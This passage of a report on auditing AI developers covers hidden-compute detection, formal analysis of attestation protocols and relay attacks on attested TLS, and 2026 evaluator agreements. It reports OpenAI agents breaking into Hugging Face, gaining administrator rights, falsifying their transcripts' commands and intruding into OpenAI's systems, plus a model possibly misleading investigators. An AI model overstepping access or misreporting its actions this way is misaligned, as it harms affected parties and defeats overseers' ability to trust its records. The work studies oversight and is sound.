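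The independence is doubtful, since D would probably choose people it trusted and all of them would face the same threats. The number of people may also fall as developers automate more of their work. And a report isn't proof, because an employee may have seen a large job without knowing that the declaration already listed it under another name. A should treat the report as a reason to request particular records, such as the register for one building in one week, which it can compare with the power and network data.

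Legal penalties give D another reason to answer honestly. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes binding requests that the EU's AI Office sent to developers on 29 August 2026, with possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Those requests concerned safety, security and copyright, but a similar one could ask D to confirm in writing that it had made no other run above 10²⁵. D's reply would not reveal a hidden run, but D could be fined for lying about one if an employee later disclosed it.

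| Evidence | What it covers | Readiness in 2026 | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' count of chips | Chips missing from the declaration, at sites they visit | Possible now, given access | Location and size of data centres |
| Location reports from chips | Chips that have moved or disappeared | Needs new or modified chips | Rough location |
| Cloud and power records | Rented chips; false claims that chips were idle | Possible now | Suppliers and scale of the business |
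| Slow links between groups of chips | Large runs across those groups | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Very little, but D can't use the chips freely |
| Rerunning random segments | False entries in D's records | Needs a site that both sides trust | Weights and data, if the site leaks |
| Network taps | Undeclared work on tapped machines | Draft design; some parts exist | Hashes and short verdicts, if the system is secure |
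| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any hidden work that somebody knows about | Possible now | Hard to limit, since employees know other secrets |

### What is feasible

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, dated November 2024, found that most of the methods it considered needed years of research. It also argued that physical access could often substitute for missing technology, so a government willing to admit inspectors would not have to wait for better chips.

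Both judgements assume that the inspected party is a state with every resource at its disposal. A company that answers to a regulator, its own staff and several cloud suppliers would find it harder to hide 10,000 chips for three months. No comparable estimate exists for such a company, but the methods possible now seem much more useful there.

Since 2025, the main progress has been in design. Harack and colleagues wanted a data centre that both sides had verified, while Cankaya's plan uses separate computers that each side trusts for itself, and mostly parts already on sale. Engineers at Amodo Design have begun to test taps and memory checks. Cankaya published the plan partly to find its flaws. It still depends on guards and inspections, and nobody has built the whole system or let experts try to defeat it.

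Cankaya also doubts that counting operations is enough. The total is a poor guide to whether a model is safe to deploy or what its users do with it, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations. A regulator could still use a correct declaration to decide which models to examine, and A could use D's chip-hours to decide where to look for models that D had not mentioned.

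For the 90 days in the example, A could reasonably report that the evidence supports 3 × 10²⁵ operations for M, and that about 10 percent of the fleet's estimated capacity remains unexplained. It should add that a run above the European threshold would fit within that unexplained capacity. D could then reduce the unexplained share by measuring utilisation or opening more of its records, or leave the regulator to decide whether 10 percent is acceptable.

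## Checking the protocol itself with formal analysis

An auditor can reach a false conclusion even if every signature, hash and cipher in the protocol works. An attacker who can't forge a signed message may still be able to obtain a genuine one and present it in the wrong place. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a short protocol that let two computers confirm each other's identity. Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe, who also devised the hierarchy of agreement conditions, found that a dishonest participant could pose as somebody else by passing messages from one conversation into another, without breaking the encryption. Specialists had been reading the protocol all that time without noticing the attack.

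Such attacks are hard to find by reading the protocol because they mix messages from several sessions. In formal analysis, the analyst writes it as exact rules, defines what should never happen, and has a program search for a way to make it happen.

### The symbolic model

Most of these searches use a symbolic model, in which messages are expressions rather than strings of bits. Only someone who holds the key K can build the expression Sign_K(*x*). The model assumes that nobody can reverse a hash, find two inputs with the same hash or guess a nonce. But the attacker controls the whole network. It can read, block, redirect and reorder messages, and build new ones from anything it has learned, in any number of sessions at once. Analysts can give the attacker particular keys to see which guarantees fail if those keys leak.

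ProVerif and Tamarin are two widely used tools. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) explains how Tamarin proves a property. Each step of the protocol is a rule that uses up some facts, produces others and records an event. Tamarin assumes the property is false and searches for a run that violates it. Any such run is an attack. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the property holds in the model for any number of sessions. The search may never end, because no program can settle every question of this kind, so analysts sometimes have to guide it with hints and intermediate results.

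ProVerif translates the protocol into logical clauses and works out what the attacker could learn or bring about. The translation simplifies the protocol, so ProVerif may report an attack that could not occur, but any property it proves holds in the model.

### A small audit protocol

Let S be D's attested machine and K its signing key. The measurement of its software is *s*, the hashes of the model and the test are *m* and *t*, the result is *r*, and A's nonce is *n*. A bare version of the audit then has two messages:

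A → S: *n*

S → A: Sign_K(*s*, *m*, *t*, *r*, *n*)

A accepts if the signature is valid, the three hashes are the expected ones, and *n* is the number it has just sent.

Now suppose the protocol has no nonce, so S returns only Sign_K(*s*, *m*, *t*, *r*), and A requests two separate runs. Tamarin would search for a case in which A accepts twice although S has tested M only once. It would check where the second signature could have come from. The attacker doesn't have K, so S must have made the signature, but S could have made it in reply to A's first request. D can therefore send the first report again, which is a replay attack.

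With the nonce restored, A's second acceptance requires a signature over a new number, *n*₂. If S starts a test only after receiving a nonce, and signs that nonce with the result, the signature over *n*₂ must come from a second run. The search ends in a contradiction, so the protocol meets the recent, injective form of one-way agreement. But the nonce has to come from A. Sardar (2026) warns in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* that a machine that chooses its own nonce can prepare evidence in advance and present it after its state has changed.

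The protocol is still unsafe if A checks only that K belongs to some genuine chip. Suppose A and D have agreed to use S, which guards are watching, but D has a second machine, S′, with the same software. D has extracted its key, K′. If D directs A's request to S′, A receives

Sign_K′(*s*, *m*, *t*, *r*′, *n*),

where *r*′ is whatever D likes, and every check passes. This is a diversion attack. Adding the name "S" to the signed message would not help, since D can use K′ to sign any name. A needs independent evidence of which key belongs to S, for instance a record it made when the guards took charge of the machine. If A accepts only that key, and K itself has not leaked, then every result A accepts follows a run on the machine A meant. Without that check, A knows only that the result came with the key of some genuine chip.

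The protocol is still open to a relay attack. Suppose A accepts the report and then sends 500 new questions over the same connection, which actually ends at W, an ordinary computer belonging to D. W had passed the nonce to S, received a genuine report and handed it to A. The report is fresh and comes from the right machine, but D can now read the questions. Sardar distinguishes a replay, which involves the same machine, from a relay, which involves another one. The hospital would be exposed in the same way if a server running a cheaper model passed on reports from a server running M.

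To prevent a relay, S can include a value, *c*, that only the two ends of a connection can compute and that differs for every connection:

S → A: Sign_K(*s*, *m*, *t*, *r*, *n*, *c*)

W has separate connections to A and S, and each connection has a different value. S signs the value for its connection to W, and A finds that it doesn't match the value for A's own connection to W. The protocol now binds the evidence to the connection, provided that S's software computes *c* itself and never signs a value that someone else supplies.

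### Diversion in attested TLS

These flaws have occurred in real systems. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, begins with a handshake in which the client and server agree on a shared secret and the server presents a certificate. A certification authority has signed the certificate to confirm that a public key belongs to a particular name. The two sides then derive keys from the shared secret to encrypt what they send. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client also learns which software the server runs.

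Intel's version, RA-TLS, creates the report before the handshake. Because it uses no nonce from the client, an old report can pass for a new one, according to a 2024 abstract for the Linux Plumbers Conference. The protocol in a draft submitted to the IETF solves that problem by creating the report during the handshake and using a nonce.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS 2026) describes another flaw in both designs. Each sends attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate, so the client checks the server's software but not its identity. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who has compromised even one such machine, anywhere in the world, can use it against every connection of this kind.

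*Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) explains that the measurement doesn't include the server's name, so a customer who asks for a particular cloud service may reach a different data centre without noticing. The remedy is to keep the ordinary certificate and add the attestation to it. Sardar tested five ways of doing this within the handshake. All five restored the check on the server's identity, but none tied the attestation report to the key that encrypts the data afterwards.

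### Seven bindings that failed

The next analysis started from a version of the protocol in which diversion was already impossible. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, summarise its results, which the security conference ESORICS accepted for publication in 2026. The researchers used ProVerif to examine seven ways of tying the evidence to a TLS connection during the handshake. The evidence could contain:

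1. the random number that every TLS client sends;
2. a separate nonce for the attestation;
3. an "early exporter", a value that both sides can compute near the start of the handshake;
4. the server's public key;
5. the attestation nonce and the early exporter;
6. the attestation nonce and the server's public key;
7. the attestation nonce, the early exporter and the server's public key.

ProVerif found relay attacks on all seven methods. Several products used the sixth, including the confidential AI computing platform Cocos AI and Contrast, from Edgeless Systems. In both, the server makes a new key pair, and the TEE signs a report containing a hash of the public key and the nonce. The report shows that a genuine TEE attested to that public key, but anyone who has the matching secret key can complete the handshake and present the report as their own.

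The other ingredients don't prevent this. A relay can pass a nonce along. In the modelled handshakes, the early exporter contains no secret, so anyone who has seen the client's opening message can compute it. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) concludes that these methods fail whenever the server's secret key leaks, and that attestation then adds little to ordinary TLS.

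The researchers distinguish three strengths of binding. The weakest ties the evidence to the secret that the two sides agree on, the middle one to the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and the strongest to the key that encrypts the customer's data. None of the seven methods achieved even the weakest. A repair that changes one of the handshake messages achieves the middle level, but the researchers doubt that any method confined to the handshake can achieve the strongest. TLS computes the key for the customer's data from a record of the handshake, which includes the evidence, so the evidence cannot also contain that key.

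### How serious is it?

The flaw in Cocos AI, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) shows that the score is based on a complex attack by someone with local access to the machine. These conditions would be a real obstacle to attacking a cloud server. In an audit, D has local access from the start, so the attack depends on whether it can obtain the secret key.

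D might do so through a physical attack on the TEE, but there are other possibilities. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point out that a faulty random number generator or a copied virtual machine could produce a predictable or repeated key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, though nobody has shown that this compromised an attested TLS system.

The draft that summarises these findings lists 14 published notices, which makes the problem look larger than it is. Three describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, under identifiers from its developers, the CVE register and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Six more report the same missing link in Contrast and in five programs from the company Privasys. The remaining five describe other problems, including a diversion flaw and errors in particular programs.

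Sardar and colleagues also compare the 7.5 with the scores of other flaws in confidential computing, which range from 2.5 to 5.9, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison is only a rough guide. Some attacks, such as TEE.fail and WireTap, have no score, but that does not mean they are harmless, because chip makers treat physical attacks as out of scope. A relay attacker may also need a physical attack to obtain the key.

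### How vendors and standards writers replied

In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the findings that nothing in their protocol tied the evidence to the connection and that its security depended entirely on the secrecy of one key. They add that the protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, and that attackers still cannot forge a report or reuse an old one. They planned to strengthen the binding first and then look into post-handshake attestation.

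Trail of Bits had done a long security review of Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp without using formal methods, and did not find the relay attack. The service originally relied on the random number that every TLS client sends, which also meant that the evidence was not guaranteed to be fresh. Meta's revised specification combines an attestation nonce with the server's public key, but the researchers consider this vulnerable to relays too. Their timeline lists no acknowledgement from Meta.

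Edgeless Systems published a notice about relay attacks on 29 July 2026. Privasys published one on 3 September, and the next day it moved two of its programs to attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had adopted a trial version of the IETF draft, and the trial version's maintainers archived its code on 22 July. In September, the researchers still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable.

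In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) objects to headlines claiming that the core of confidential computing was broken. Van Lare argues that the researchers broke one way of combining attestation with a connection, not the hardware or attestation itself. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design. In that design, a TEE must pass attestation before it receives a shared secret, which the two ends then use to set up their connection. This avoids the timing problem, but anyone who extracted the shared secret could pose as an attested machine, so this design also depends on keeping a key inside the TEE.

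Hannes Tschofenig, Thomas Fossati and their co-authors withdrew the IETF draft on 23 July 2026. Several of them wrote a successor that keeps attestation in the handshake, changes the binding and adds a second attestation later. Sardar and colleagues object that the new binding still contains no shared secret. They accept that the later attestation may prevent relays, but see no reason to keep the earlier one if it does. In March, Reddy (2026) had already announced another proposal with Tschofenig. It addresses the client's separate checks of the evidence and the server's key, which make relays possible.

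The IETF's SEAT working group, which is responsible for adding attestation to TLS, includes formal analysis in its charter. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for the group, but it is not a group decision. Its co-authors include Fossati and Reddy, so people on both sides of the dispute agree on much of the aim. The version on the IETF's site calls binding evidence to the connection "paramount", proposes that attestation complement authentication, and ties the evidence to a particular machine. The small audit protocol needed the same repairs.

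### Attesting after the handshake

If the client waits until the handshake is over to request attestation, both sides already have all the keys. In the proposal that Sardar favours, the client and server first complete a standard TLS handshake with an ordinary certificate, which prevents diversion. The client then sends a nonce, and the server's TEE returns a report covering the nonce and a value that both sides have derived from the connection's secrets, like *c* in the small protocol. A relay that had stolen the server's TLS key could still open a connection to the client, but it could not get an honest TEE to sign the value for that connection. An attacker with the attestation key could sign the value itself.

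The main drawback of attestation after the handshake is that the client connects before it knows what is at the other end. Miladinovic and colleagues point out that the first data could flow before attestation is complete. A would have to hold back its questions, and D its weights, until the report had passed. Attestation during the handshake avoids that risk, since the client can refuse the connection before sending anything. But many services need to repeat the attestation while a connection is open, so they would have to support a later check anyway.

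In April 2026 Sardar knew of no attack on attestation after the handshake, but a formal proof was still in progress. Sardar co-wrote the proposal and so has an interest in the outcome. The evidence against the seven earlier methods is stronger. The researchers published their ProVerif files for others to run, vendors have confirmed the flaw, and Sardar and colleagues report that several IETF participants reproduced the results.

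### Proofs about the hardware

An analysis of TLS usually assumes that the TEE produces accurate reports, so the TEE's own procedures need a separate check. Paradžik and colleagues modelled the software interface of SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protected virtual machines. They tested nearly a hundred properties in Tamarin and proved most of the important ones, including secrecy and freshness.

Paradžik and colleagues also found that messages between a protected virtual machine and the processor's firmware do not identify the machine they belong to. In the model, an attacker could exploit this weakness to partly undermine the integrity of an attestation report. The problem concerns live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one computer to another. They could not try the attack on real hardware because open-source software did not yet fully support live migration.

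AMD's specification did not define security properties for the interface, so Paradžik and colleagues had to write their own. Their model left out low-level threats such as memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The BadRAM attack, published later that year, used memory aliasing. It did not contradict their proofs, because the model did not cover attacks at that level.

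Sardar (2024) lists formal studies of attestation in Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE, and in Intel TDX. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* covers TDX and Arm's equivalent, and mentions that a team at Intel was adopting the models for further work.

Symbolic tools assume that signatures are secure. Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption with a different method in *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*. They defined a game in which an attacker may request signatures on messages of its choice and wins by producing a valid signature that it did not receive. They proved that anyone who could forge an attestation could also win this game, which means the attestation is secure if the signature scheme is. A computer program checked each step of the proof. They found it infeasible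 to prove the security of the signature algorithms in the same framework.

This proof covers forgery but not relay attacks, because every report in a relay attack is genuine. An auditor who read only that an attestation protocol had been "formally verified" could easily miss this limit.

### What a proof leaves open

The same thing can happen within a single line of research. The first ProVerif study of attested TLS found diversion but missed the relay flaw that later received a CVE number. The researchers discovered that flaw only after they asked more precisely which connection key the evidence belonged to. A proof covers only the properties the analyst specified, so A should read those properties as carefully as the result.

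It should read the assumptions just as carefully. Sardar's 2025 study of attested TLS assumed that the client already had the right reference values and that the process of measuring the software was sound. It also excluded attacks that change the software after it is checked but before it is used. In September 2026, Privasys published a notice about a weakness of that kind in one of its programs.

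*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a formal analysis can leave to an assumption. Its protocol uses Tamarin-checked rules to attest an ordinary application that calls on a TEE. The paper assumes that nobody can alter the operating system's core after start-up, or the program that measures the application. That may be reasonable for a company protecting its own servers against intruders, but in an audit, D administers the machine and may have a motive to alter both.

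A correct protocol can also have a faulty implementation. One version of Cocos AI could accept evidence from an AMD machine even if the field that should tie the evidence to the session was empty. In the small protocol, this is as if S was supposed to sign *n* and the connection's details, but A's software did not check that they were present. A Tamarin model in which A always makes this check would never reveal the error. In Contrast, the fault was in the rules it generated, which did not detect every substitution of one software package for another. Tests that give a program deliberately incomplete evidence are a better way to find such mistakes.

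Physical attacks are easier to include. The analyst can add a rule that gives the attacker a key and check which properties still hold. This shows which properties depend on the key staying secret, but not how likely D is to extract it from a particular chip. A needs the laboratory evidence on hardware attacks to judge that.

Missing evidence is the hardest case for an audit. In the symbolic model, the attacker can block any message, so no protocol can guarantee that A will receive a report of every run. A proof can at most establish a weaker condition, for instance that A will notice a gap in a numbered series of runs. The tool examines only the protocol's messages, so inspections and inventories are needed to establish whether the series includes every machine that could run M.

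### Has anyone verified an AI audit protocol?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a ProVerif or Tamarin proof of a complete AI audit, from the submission of a model to a customer's check of the result. The closest work covers only parts of an audit. Researchers have analysed how platforms such as Cocos AI connect to their users, and found the relay flaw. Miladinovic and colleagues intended to check any replacement with ProVerif or Tamarin before putting it into service. The paper on constant-size evidence structures includes mathematical proofs, but only for its records.

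Attestable Audits would suit formal analysis because Schnabl and colleagues have already written it as a sequence of messages. An analyst could check whether D and A, who verify the attestation separately, always accept the same machine, then repeat the check with an attacker who holds another machine's attestation key. A simple relay would not reveal A's test, because A encrypts it to a key held in the TEE, but this protection would fail if that key leaked.

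The paper's pseudocode mistakenly leaves the score out of the signature. Using Tamarin to check where the score in a published record came from would also expose this error.

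## What developers and auditors exchange in 2026

The audits that AI developers accepted in 2026 relied far more on contracts and access than on cryptography. Auditors received laptops, desks, transcripts and interviews, and mostly had to trust that the developer's records were genuine and complete.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented exchange followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the exchange from the auditors' side. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, sent two employees, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research joined them. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. The visits totaled six days, and the auditors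 questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could ask for records but depended on OpenAI to produce them. One set came from a message board that the agents had improvised inside a store of software packages. METR reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files from the board's 1.2 million entries. The other set was transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss an agent that had helped the others without touching Hugging Face. After METR pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board, and the total rose to about 1,300.

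To test whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so the recorded actions covered only a little over 90 percent. (With 100 messages, the standard error of such a figure is about three percentage points.) OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the comparison could reveal an accidental gap but not a conversation missing from both. Agents had also exchanged files through outside services, but METR judged that these carried only a small share of the relevant messages.

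The integrity of the records was also uncertain. By 19 July the agents had gained administrator rights over machines that ran the software store, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. METR could have checked if an outside witness had held hashes of the board from 13 July. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, METR also found that an agent had made its record show a different command from the one it ran, which hashes would not have exposed. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

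OpenAI also told METR that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign of redaction. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found repeated errors in the model's analyses and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned remedies or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI in September about reports that its agents had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website over several weeks. He also cited a report that OpenAI had given the investigators only one week of data. According to METR, the agreed period was 18 days, but almost all the transcripts came from the last seven. METR could not have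 established from either period how long the agents had been behaving this way.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the evaluators will test models and safeguards, follow decisions about training and release, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic said the exact details were "still being worked out".

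Anthropic announced more specific terms for METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risks.

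With this access, METR can find evidence that Anthropic did not select for it, which the Hugging Face investigators could hardly do. To hide a training run from METR, Anthropic would probably have to hide it from many of its own staff. But six people can read only a small part of what a large developer writes down. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR with the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, because those examiners work in whole teams backed by decades of experience. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up. John Strand, who owns a security company, welcomed the agreement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. METR could lessen the problem Krell describes by choosing some of the records it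 reads at random, to at least estimate how much it had missed.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, giving each its own task and access. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in a magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

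| Organisation | Task | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, some of them unreleased; training data; flagged behaviour; records of interventions | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
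| METR | Assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Access and resources that the two sides agree on | Narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves all of these in advance |
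| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The claim about internal use is the hardest to support, because it requires showing that something did not happen anywhere in the company. If Apollo looked only at behaviour that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, it would miss any attempts the monitors had missed. It therefore needs either a sample of unflagged activity or good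 evidence that the monitors rarely miss attempts.

According to thezvi, OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, but the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer embedded work to follow.

### Proof, access and the developer's word

Sorted by what a relying party would have to trust, the arrangements look much alike.

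| Arrangement | Technical proof | What access can establish | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face incident | None; sampling showed that two sets of OpenAI's records largely agreed | What the agents wrote and did, where the records are sound | That the transcripts were unredacted, and that the searches had found the relevant ones |
| Accenture at Anthropic | None announced | How models behave in Accenture's tests; how managers reach decisions | The terms of access, until the two companies publish them |
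| METR at Anthropic | None announced | Whether internal records and staff bear out Anthropic's claims | That the systems METR can see include all the relevant ones |
| Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | None announced | How selected models, tests and monitors perform | That OpenAI's selection is representative |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | None announced | What happens inside a model during the runs Goodfire sees | That those runs are the ones that matter |

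Access can replace some technical proofs. An evaluator who runs a test in person knows the result is new without a nonce. Binding the result to a specific model is harder because the evaluator sees the model's name on a screen, not its weights, but the developer could let the evaluator hash the weights file. Completeness depends on access to the whole company, and only METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to providing that. None of the announced tasks includes checking that customers get the model the evaluators examined.

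### The four assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which give a rough way to rank these arrangements. They recommended that all advanced AI start at AAL-1, which they regarded as the peak of existing practice, and that the leading developers aim for AAL-2 in the near term.

| Level | Evidence and access | Duration | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
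| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's own statements, with tests of particular systems | Weeks | Any false statement that looks plausible |
| AAL-2 | Evidence the auditors gather themselves, including non-public records from across the company | Months | Undisclosed training runs and deliberate deception |
| AAL-3 | Enough to catch most concealment | Not feasible in January 2026 | Corrupted hardware supply chains; collusion among several parties |
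| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that matters | Not feasible in January 2026 | Very little, if it works as intended |

The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit any single level. The investigators read raw evidence that an AAL-1 auditor might never see, but their work lasted six days, less than even an AAL-1 audit. Apollo's work lasted four months, which matches AAL-2, but OpenAI's control over Apollo's sources looks more like AAL-1. METR's agreement with Anthropic is the best candidate for AAL-2, if the six evaluators stay for months and are free in practice to investigate what they want.

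Costs vary as much as access. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI in its six days, not counting salaries. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year between them. That money is meant to build a line of work, not to pay for one audit.

Nothing in the autumn agreements suggests that AAL-3 is feasible yet. Protected chips can now run large models with little overhead, which removes one obstacle, but an AAL-3 audit would also have to rule out hidden computing, and the methods for that are still drafts and prototypes. Brundage and colleagues wanted the leading companies to start early trials of AAL-3 methods, but Anthropic and OpenAI have so far focused on giving external auditors access.

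### What the law lets an auditor see

Few laws specify exactly what an auditor must see. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. Only the regulator has that power, so an auditor hired by a developer has to rely on the EU's code of practice, which developers may choose to sign. The code calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It also calls for "appropriate" access but does not define in practice what that means, so a developer and an evaluator can both cite the code and still disagree about whether the evaluator should see the training data.

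In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the state designate private organisations to certify models, and California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state.

At the federal level there were only pledges and proposals. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for independent evaluations. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the November agreements. The accord is voluntary, so an evaluator who gets too little access cannot enforce it. According to an article on Rep. Lieu's website, six House members from both parties have proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models, by auditors whom the Department of Commerce would accredit. Blumenthal's Senate bill would also make independent audits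 mandatory.

A lawsuit may make a developer disclose more than any of these. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Each side in a lawsuit can usually demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do.

### Who may publish

At Anthropic, an evaluator's right to publish depends on its tier. Lowest-tier evaluators, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without permission. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, can also publish freely, but Anthropic can ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model design. According to UA.News, METR may describe the kind of material it removed and say whether it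 thinks the removal was justified.

OpenAI had much wider powers over the Hugging Face report. METR could always describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR had put more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning into a private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. After OpenAI commented on the draft, METR itself changed the tone and emphasis. In return, METR stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text said so. Readers can therefore tell whether METR thinks the redactions mattered, but they have to trust its judgement.

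Apollo's terms at OpenAI lie in between. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that.

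A report with no redactions may still leave out most of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a risk report in which Anthropic marked no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

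### When a developer refuses

OpenAI has turned down one request for logs. Casar, a US congressman, complained that the company had not sent him the records he requested about July's incidents and had instead referred him to its own publications and the METR investigation. That investigation could not replace the logs, because METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication or set out to confirm its claims. In Common Dreams, two experts note that everyone known to have examined the break-in did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

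An auditor without such powers can still attach consequences to a refusal. If a company withholds records from its financial auditors, they must first ask it to reconsider. If it won't, and the missing records could matter, the auditors qualify their opinion, or decline to give one if the effect could extend to the accounts as a whole. A court can go further and draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it.

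The financial auditors' rule seems the better default for AI, because an automatic presumption of guilt would push developers to hand over data they should protect. If D refuses to show A the logs of its other runs of A's test, A should report that it could not determine whether 12 percent was a typical score. An adverse inference would make sense if D had promised to keep those logs and then lost them, or if it had rejected every secure way of showing them.

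Refusals also have little effect unless they are public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that, in an earlier pilot, METR offered the developers it was assessing a "silent exit option". Such an offer may persuade a nervous company to take part, but if companies with bad results can leave unnoticed, the published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is.

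### Appeals without disclosure

A wrongly flagged developer may be unable to clear itself without revealing secret evidence. Suppose A reports that D's public service fails a statistical comparison with M, and D replies that the cause is a harmless change in confidential software. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The published terms of the autumn agreements cover corrections and redactions but include little about what happens if the two sides still disagree.

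D could appeal to a second auditor that neither side had chosen alone. At the time of the finding, A and D would each commit to their evidence. The second auditor would then examine the software on D's premises or inside a TEE, repeat the comparison with new questions, and publish only whether the finding was upheld, overturned or left undecided. The public would see the commitments and the verdict but not the software.

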